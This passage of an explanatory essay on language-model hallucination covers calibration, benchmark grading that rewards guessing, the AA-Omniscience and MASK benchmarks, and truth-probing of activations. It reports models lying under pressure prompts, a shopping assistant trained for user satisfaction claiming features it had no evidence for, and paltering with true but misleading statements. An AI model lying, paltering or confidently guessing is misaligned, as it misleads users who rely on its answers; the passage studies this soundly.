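These errors were rare, however. With the child's introduction, the basic Mistral model got 691 of 19,607 trivia questions wrong after the researchers removed borderline cases. If a fifth of those errors were high-certainty, such errors made up about 0.7% of the questions. The text in Bob's test also partly encourages mistakes, because it describes him as the weaker student and tells him to guess.

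Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, and in two of them the model's answer is defensible. Gemma answered "species richness", the usual term for the number of species in an area, but the answer key has "biodiversity". Another model answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She did in the 2018 remake, but the key lists only June Lockhart, from the original series.

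The experiment still shows that a model can be certain and wrong even when it knows the correct answer. Resampling would miss many of these errors, but rewording the question might expose them, since the model answers correctly without the introduction. *HACK* (2025), which treats knowledge and certainty separately, reports that some methods for reducing hallucinations work well on average but fail disproportionately on these cases.

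A model can also give a wrong answer when it has assigned substantial probability to the right one. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, this was true of 16% to 47% of the hallucinations from instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models, and the share rose with model size. A user who sees only the final wording cannot tell these errors from wrong answers that the model gave with 98% probability.

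### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Kalai and colleagues take the idea from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, which used the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If group b has n_b of the N answers, the error is

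Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|.

The table works this out for 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 15 | 3 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 10 | 2 |

The calibration error is 9 percentage points. The model is overconfident in its most confident answers and underconfident in its least confident ones. If all 100 answers were put in one group, the measured error would be 5 points (69% average confidence against 64% accuracy), because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out. Published calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators grouped the answers the same way.

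A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is useless for finding errors. If a model that is right 64% of the time gave every answer a confidence of 64%, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A model that gave every right answer 60% and every wrong answer 59% would have an AUROC of 1 but poor calibration.

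Calibration can also change during training. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

### The hedged falsehood and the lucky guess

Suppose a model writes, "The lighthouse probably opened in 1874, but I'm not certain," and the register gives 1871. The date is wrong, but the definition does not count the answer as a hallucination because the model didn't assert the date confidently. This is correct if the hedge suits the evidence, just as a historian working from a damaged inscription could reasonably write the same sentence.

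But "probably" implies a better than even chance. If only one in ten of the dates the model hedges with "probably" is right, the hedge is misleading too. A model could also avoid meeting the definition by adding "probably" to everything it says.

Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their framework but include "X is 70% likely to be true", which they consider falsifiable. A single outcome can't falsify it, though, since something with a 70% chance of being true is false 30% of the time. An evaluator has to collect many claims hedged at 70% and check whether about 70% of them are true. The definition therefore needs a calibration test alongside it, or a model could make any number of false claims without penalty by hedging them.

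A lucky guess is the opposite case. Suppose someone asks for a stranger's birthday, and the model flatly states 12 October without any basis. If the date is right, the claim agrees with the evidence, so it isn't a hallucination under the definition. The only exception is the "either" reading with other samples included, since those samples would probably give other dates.

Clearing the claim is reasonable because the user now has the right date. The problem is the model's habit of guessing. If it answered 365 such questions in the same way, it would get about 364 wrong, and a user could not tell the one right answer from the others. Judging the habit requires a score over many questions that treats guessing differently from knowing, which plain accuracy doesn't do.

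### Why some errors follow from training

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two causes, the way models learn from text and the way developers grade them. The first part of the argument concerns base models, which have only learned to predict text. It makes the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors:

1. Training pushes a model to match the distribution of the text it learns from.
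2. Anyone can use the resulting model to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold.
3. If this classifier makes mistakes, the model also generates errors, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.
4. No classifier can reliably recognize true statements about facts that follow no pattern and are missing from the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday.
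5. The model will therefore generate errors about such facts.

The third step is the mathematical core. Let m be the classifier's error rate on a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. Let v be the number of acceptable answers to each question, and e the number of wrong ones. Then

share of the model's outputs that are wrong ≥ 2m − v/e − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold, which is 1/e. For birthdays, v is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and e is 364, so v/e is only about 0.5%.

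Suppose a model can correctly give 80% of the birthdays people ask about and has no information about the other 20%. For each birthday in that 20%, it gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the true statements, which make up half the test, so its error rate, m, is 10%. When the model has to produce a date, it gets almost all of that 20% wrong, so its own error rate is nearly 20%, about twice the classifier's.

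A model is perfectly calibrated if it gives each possible date for an unknown birthday a probability of 1 in 365, since each date is right one time in 365. These probabilities reflect complete ignorance, but the software prints one date without its probability. The hallucination comes from the mismatch between the date's low token probability and wording that expresses no doubt.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small in a base model. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. Training should already have made such an easy improvement.

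They then estimate how many facts a model will have to guess. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a method Alan Turing devised, the chance that the next statement is about someone new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The model must guess in those cases, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of this result, which left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

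Some errors don't fit this pattern. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word contains all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and got the right answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model, and other errors to falsehoods in the training text.

The result is also compatible with a language model that never hallucinates. A program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. It would match the distribution of ordinary text badly, as the theorem requires of a model that makes no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating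 by abstaining.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers could teach base models to abstain through further training. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore, on average, an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain.

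Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

Their solution is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

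p − (1 − p)k.

This is greater than zero only if p(1 + k) > k, or p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets k/(1 + k) equal to t. Solving for k gives

k = t/(1 − t).

The table applies this rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
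| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Stating the penalty for errors matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. If the instructions don't mention a penalty, a cautious model will do better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, and neither is best overall. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can adjust to every threshold. An evaluator can then test whether it answers when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstains when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

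Kalai and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In it, they call tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations. They want developers to add open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks, because tests designed specifically for hallucination rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on.

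The arithmetic behind the argument about grading is sound, but how much of the problem grading explains is less certain. The 2025 paper does not compare models trained under the two scoring rules, so it does not show how far hallucinations would fall if benchmarks changed. Some errors would also remain after any such change. For example, a model that gives "hydrogen gas" a 98% probability will still answer when the threshold is 90%.

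### What abstaining leaves undone

Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining can reduce hallucinations, but they object to treating calibration as the whole problem, because abstaining can hide a gap in an agent's knowledge without filling it. They return to the agent that has to complete a payment on a web page. Suppose the page has a "Submit" button, but the agent's internal picture of the page leaves it out. A well-calibrated agent may recognize its uncertainty and say that it doesn't know how to complete the payment. It has said nothing false, but the customer still hasn't paid.

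This is a good reason not to judge a model by its hallucination rate alone. It is a weaker objection to Kalai and colleagues, because they don't claim that abstaining supplies missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues' own formal definition also wouldn't count the agent as hallucinating. The two teams disagree more about whether "hallucination" should refer to the false statement or to the faulty understanding behind it than about what abstaining achieves.

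Abstaining can also lead to a better answer if it prompts a search. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, suggests that models with limited knowledge but low hallucination rates may be particularly suitable for work with external tools. Such a model can look up what it doesn't know instead of guessing.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmark tests how well models recall facts and whether they abstain when they can't. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an AI agent generated the original version's 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industrial sources.

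The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining scores zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile when confidence is above 50%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%.

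The rate can also favour a model whose answers are less reliable. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 20/70 = 29% |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 30/90 = 33% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 10 |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate than Model A, but its answers are more likely to be wrong. Model A's rate is high partly because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer on which it could abstain. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer. To decide whether to believe an answer, a user needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong.

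In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, but the hallucination rate shows it well here because both models failed on the same share of questions.

The rate is less helpful when models differ greatly in knowledge. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small is unlikely to know most of the answers, so it probably got this rate by abstaining on nearly every question.

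In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the original version. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

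Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has the lowest hallucination rate as measured by Artificial Analysis. The trade-off is that Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since its net score was no higher than Fable's 46.

The published figures are also enough to estimate how Carbon's and Fable's answers break down. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate determine its accuracy, and Fable's net score and accuracy determine its hallucination rate.

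| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Unlike in the example of models A and B, the more cautious model here also gives more reliable answers. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable but makes about a fifth as many errors.

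Carbon's 11% is also far below the 88% that The Decoder reported for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. The change in the questions probably explains little of this difference, because removing questions that nearly every model gets right should barely affect a rate that excludes right answers. Google's newer models seem to abstain much more readily, although the figures don't show whether changes in grading contributed.

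With error rates this low, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. If the key were wrong on 2% of the questions, almost half of Carbon's apparent errors could be right answers. Memorized questions seem to be less of a problem. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable wins by 68 points to 59 with no penalty, but Carbon wins by 54 to 46 with the benchmark's penalty of 1. They would tie at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%. A user who can easily check each answer might prefer Fable, while someone who will act on the answers unchecked should prefer Carbon. This comparison assumes that both models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. An open-rubric test would show whether Fable abstains more when told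 that a wrong answer loses nine points.

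## Error, lying and indifference to truth

Penalties for wrong answers, like the definition itself, apply to what a model outputs and not to how the output came about. Suppose a model tells a visitor that the Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874, when the register gives 1871. That sentence could have at least three histories:

- *Ignorance:* the date was missing from the training text, and the model produced a plausible Victorian year.
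- *Failed retrieval:* the model learned the date and usually gives it, but something in the wording of this question led to 1874.
- *Misreporting:* the model's internal state represents the date as 1871, but the operator's instructions mention that the gift shop has 2,000 mugs marked 1874 to sell.

The register contradicts the sentence in every case, so the evidence test counts them all as hallucinations. The self-consistency test can't separate them either. A model that lacks the date may give other years in other samples, and a model that failed to retrieve the date or misreported it may give 1871 when the wording changes or nobody mentions the mugs. But the remedies differ. A model that lacks the date needs a source or should abstain, a better prompt may fix failed retrieval, and misreporting needs different instructions or training.

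### Ignorance and failed retrieval

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors caused by ignorance from failures to retrieve known facts in three small open models. They asked each question six times, counting the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if none were. They left out questions that a model got right only some of the time, so their results cover only the two extremes. Some of the team used the same test in later work on high-certainty errors.

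They then added different texts before the questions that each model could answer correctly. The mildest was a request for answers that were "entirely factual and precise". The harshest contained three other questions with wrong answers. The table gives the share of the original questions that each model then got wrong.

| Model | Trivia, asked to be factual | Trivia, after wrong answers | Google queries, asked to be factual | Google queries, after wrong answers |
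|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 18.3% | 9.7% | 21.8% |

Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but put it in the Pacific when asked to be factual. A model can therefore get a fact wrong after learning it, even with no false information in the prompt. Some of these errors may have occurred because the "factual" prompt included only one worked example, while the original included three.

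Simhi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts but only about 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance, which supports treating the two kinds of error separately. However, the researchers had picked questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another, so almost any third prompt would probably have corrected some of the errors. A prefix with no instruction would have been a useful comparison.

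A simple classifier using the models' internal states partly distinguished right answers, ignorance and failed retrieval. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, while the classifier was right 60% to 70% of the time after the prompt with wrong answers and about 50% after the milder ones. This is evidence that the three cases differ internally, but the classifier is too inaccurate to diagnose a single answer.

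The models knew many of the same facts but failed on different ones. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap was about 0.6 to 0.8 for known facts but only 0.1 to 0.36 for failures on shared facts. Asking a second model should therefore work well when the first fails to retrieve a fact it knows.

### MASK: inconsistency as lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make a similar comparison between prompts but interpret a mismatch as dishonesty. They define lying as making a statement one believes to be false, with the intention that someone else accept it as true. MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

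1. The model answers a "pressure prompt", in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure.
2. The model answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise the model has no belief on the matter.
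4. A judge model converts each answer into a value, and a program compares the values. A pressured answer that differs from the belief is a lie, but an evasive one isn't.

This test treats a model's neutral answers as its belief if they agree with each other, and treats its answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. The test uses the facts only for a separate accuracy score. The lighthouse example shows how far its verdicts can differ from those of the evidence test.

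| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | MASK | Evidence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1871 | 1874 | Lie | Fails |
| All 1874 | 1874 | Honest | Fails |
| All 1874 | 1871 | Lie | Passes |
| 1871, 1874 and 1869 | 1874 | No belief, so no lie | Fails |

By this standard, a model that keeps repeating the same error under pressure is mistaken but honest, while one that abandons its mistaken belief and happens to give the right date has lied. Calling this a lie matches the ordinary view that someone can try to lie and tell the truth by accident.

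Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, four of which are shown in the table. The third column includes examples where the model had no belief, and the fourth excludes them.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
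| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

Claude gave the largest share of honest answers of any model. But it lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples when the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier and have successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

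The main conclusion was that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, which inflates the scores of weak models. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate, mainly because it seldom had both a consistent belief and a clear answer under pressure. Leaving out examples without a belief weakened the negative correlation, and on the measure with ten runs it disappeared. The evidence that larger models are less honest is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are not more honest.

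Showing that a mismatch is a lie is harder. Ren and colleagues relied on the scenarios to imply an intention to deceive and did not check for one. Some of the prompts are requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. The resulting text may do harm, but it isn't clearly the model's own assertion, any more than a debate speech written on request would be. It also doesn't deceive the user who requested it.

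Failed retrieval can also produce a mismatch. The models Simhi and colleagues tested got 4% to 13% of known facts wrong when the added text was only a request to be factual or a request in the voice of an invented character. Neither request gave the models a reason to deceive, but MASK's comparison would label those errors as lies. A baseline of that size would explain only a fraction of GPT-4o's 44.5%, though the baseline could differ for other models and questions. An evaluator could measure it directly by adding prompts that resemble the pressure prompts but contain no incentive to say anything false.

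Ren and colleagues cite GPT-4o's admissions of lying as support. After it answered, they asked it a question designed to remove the pressure, and its reports of whether it had lied matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. However, a model that had failed to retrieve a fact might also retrieve it once the prompt changed, and then reject its earlier answer. The admissions confirm that GPT-4o gave answers it would otherwise reject, but they don't show why it gave them.

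A system prompt asking for honesty raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2%, and training that adjusted internal representations raised Llama-2-13B's by 13.1%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also changes a model's internal states and tests its method on MASK.

### The argument that the output is bullshit

A model can lie only if it has beliefs to contradict. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's falsehoods are neither lies nor hallucinations, because the program has no concern for truth. They call its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about their article, quotes Frankfurt's distinction between lies, which misrepresent the facts and the speaker's beliefs about them, and bullshit, which misrepresents what the speaker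 is trying to do and need not be false. For example, a student who pads out an essay on a book they haven't read may get everything right by luck.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds. *Hard bullshit* comes with an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, while *soft bullshit* requires only indifference to truth. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind goes like this:

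1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to truth.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. True sentences are often likely ones, but accuracy is then a by-product.
4. In either case, ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and its output is soft bullshit.

They are more tentative about the hard kind. If a program's function can count as an intention, then ChatGPT's intention is to seem like a normal conversation partner, which misleads people about what they are dealing with. They accept that this depends on disputed views about minds.

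The conclusion that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit applies to all of them, including the correct answers, so it can't replace the definition as a way of separating hallucinations from other outputs. A passenger who learns that all of a model's statements about the ferry are bullshit still doesn't know which ones to check.

The second step also seems to prove too much. A thermometer has no intentions, but nobody would call its readings bullshit, because its makers designed it to give the right temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider a similar objection about rocks and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements of fact. But a digital thermometer's display also looks like a statement of fact. The makers' purpose is what matters, so the argument depends on the claim about design even if ChatGPT has no intentions. That claim applies better to a model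 trained only to predict text than to one whose developers also reward right answers.

Their practical argument now looks weaker. They thought that talk of hallucination encouraged people to connect models to real sources, and that connecting them had mostly failed. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, argues that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He also thinks that in education the word undermines efforts to reduce the harm from these tools and hides opportunities to use them well. In his view, earlier replies to Hicks, Humphries and Slater addressed their argument only partly or not on its own terms.

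### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, treat indifference as a matter of degree that an experiment can measure. If a model is indifferent to truth, what it claims should not depend on what it believes. They estimate its belief, p, by turning the statement into a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of the answer. Its claim, y, is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is

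1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, m₀ is its average belief in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, q is the share of statements it calls true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| What the model claims, in that order | r | Index |
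|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, false, true | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

The model is sincere in the top row and systematically lying in the next. Both rows have a low index because a liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes, and only the sign of r distinguishes them. An honest mistake also leaves the index low, since the model claims what it believes. If the model calls every statement true, m₀ and the index are undefined, even though agreeing to everything is about as indifferent to truth as a speaker can be.

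Liang and colleagues used two small Llama models as shopping assistants. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had private information that showed the cheapest product had the feature, showed it did not, or was not enough to tell. They compared each model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

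| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it. This poses a problem for the claim that language models are indifferent to truth by design, because the assistant's claims followed its information fairly closely before the training, and a particular reward then weakened the connection. The result doesn't show that all training on human feedback has this effect, because a developer can also reward accuracy.

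Like MASK, the index compares two model outputs and calls one of them the belief. In the index, the two outputs are in different formats.

The experiment also measured *paltering*, a kind of misleading answer that the definition doesn't cover. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, for example by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Every sentence can agree with the evidence and with the rest of the answer. After the training, paltering reduced the benefit shoppers got from their choices more than any other form of bullshit did. Its estimated effect went from −0.49 before the training to −0.89 after it, compared with −0.53 for unverified claims after the training.

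Those estimates rely on a judge model's labels, and people agreed with one another about what to label only slightly more than expected by chance. Their agreement was 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority whenever at least 80% of people agreed, so it seems reliable on clear cases.

### Searching for truth inside the model

A more direct approach would be to read a belief from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, without using labels for which statements were true. They relied on consistency alone, reasoning that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features in a model would.

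Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It records the activations for each and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the words themselves matter less. A probe then converts the activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

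(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. This is the negation rule that Paleka and colleagues applied to forecasts. The second term is meant to stop a probe from satisfying that rule by answering 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
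| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all now obsolete, on ten sets of questions. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of the questions, a probe trained without the correct answers was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups is "true", so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. This raised the first probe's score a little, because it could never fall below 50%.

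The most interesting test put questions with wrong answers before the real ones. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to keep information that the answers no longer reflected, which is consistent with failed retrieval or misreporting. But the misleading text had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

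Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how useful a probe is for detecting lies. Detecting a lie requires identifying what the model believes, even when that belief is false. These tests would lower a probe's score for correctly identifying a false belief that the model holds consistently.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency requirement as truth. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe can give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is zero. The confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss by answering every question with h, even if h is unrelated to truth.

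This is Russell's objection to the coherence theory in another form, since many sets of answers are consistent and only one of them is true. A real probe has less freedom than the proof allows, because it can use only information that a simple formula can extract from the activations. Probes might still have tracked truth in practice if it were the most prominent feature, but the DeepMind team's experiments found settings where they predicted some other prominent feature instead. If each question came with a stranger's opinion of the answer, a probe that tracked the opinion would look just as consistent as one that tracked the truth, because the stranger can't hold that both "Yes" and "No" are right.

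*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the difficulty to subtracting the averages. This removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Probes trained on graded answers avoid this problem, because the grades specify what to look for. Tan and colleagues' 2025 classifiers could partly detect stable errors this way, as could Darshan and colleagues' 2026 classifier for diffusion models. However, the graded answers may have to come from the model being tested. Simhi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a model's own answers were better at detecting its errors on facts it had learned than classifiers trained on ready-made true and false answers. Even a good score shows only that the activations contain information about which answers are right.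 Calling a false answer a lie would also require evidence that the model used that information when it produced the answer.

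## Other definitions tested on the same cases

The simplest alternative to the consistency definition is that a hallucination is a confident false statement. This definition doesn't depend on the model's internal state, its other statements or the sources it was given.

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". The word "plausible" excludes errors such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which they class as misspelling. They count a text as a hallucination if it contains at least one falsehood, and they never count "I don't know" as one.

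This definition matches what most users care about, but an evaluator must know the truth to apply it, so it also requires a reference. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues mark all three wrong. An evaluator can check the exchange's listings for the fund, but there is no complete list of what PGGB might stand for.

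### Conflict with the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a second definition, under which an output is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. The paper calls the first kind extrinsic and the second intrinsic. This is a third meaning of "extrinsic", different from those used by Maynez and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues. The paper treats correctness about the world separately, as factuality.

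The examples concern the Summer Olympics, as of December 2024. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. This is false, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it isn't a hallucination because it matches the training data. The answer "Cape Town" is a hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games. A model also hallucinates if it is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked where the document places them.

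Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because the remedies differ. A model that abstains more will hallucinate less, but it won't know more facts, which retrieval can supply. The chatbots that gave Full Fact last year's figure for the asylum payment needed newer information, and a definition that distinguishes them from a model that invents a figure is useful.

Bang and colleagues' definition also exempts any output that some part of the training data supports, even if the rest contradicts it. They therefore class TruthfulQA, the test of popular myths, as a measure of factuality rather than hallucination. If the bixonimania preprints were in a chatbot's training data, its claim that the disease was real would be exempt too.

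Bang and colleagues argue that an evaluator can define hallucination by reference to the model, whereas people may dispute what is true. But developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check an answer against that data. Bang and colleagues use two substitutes for it.

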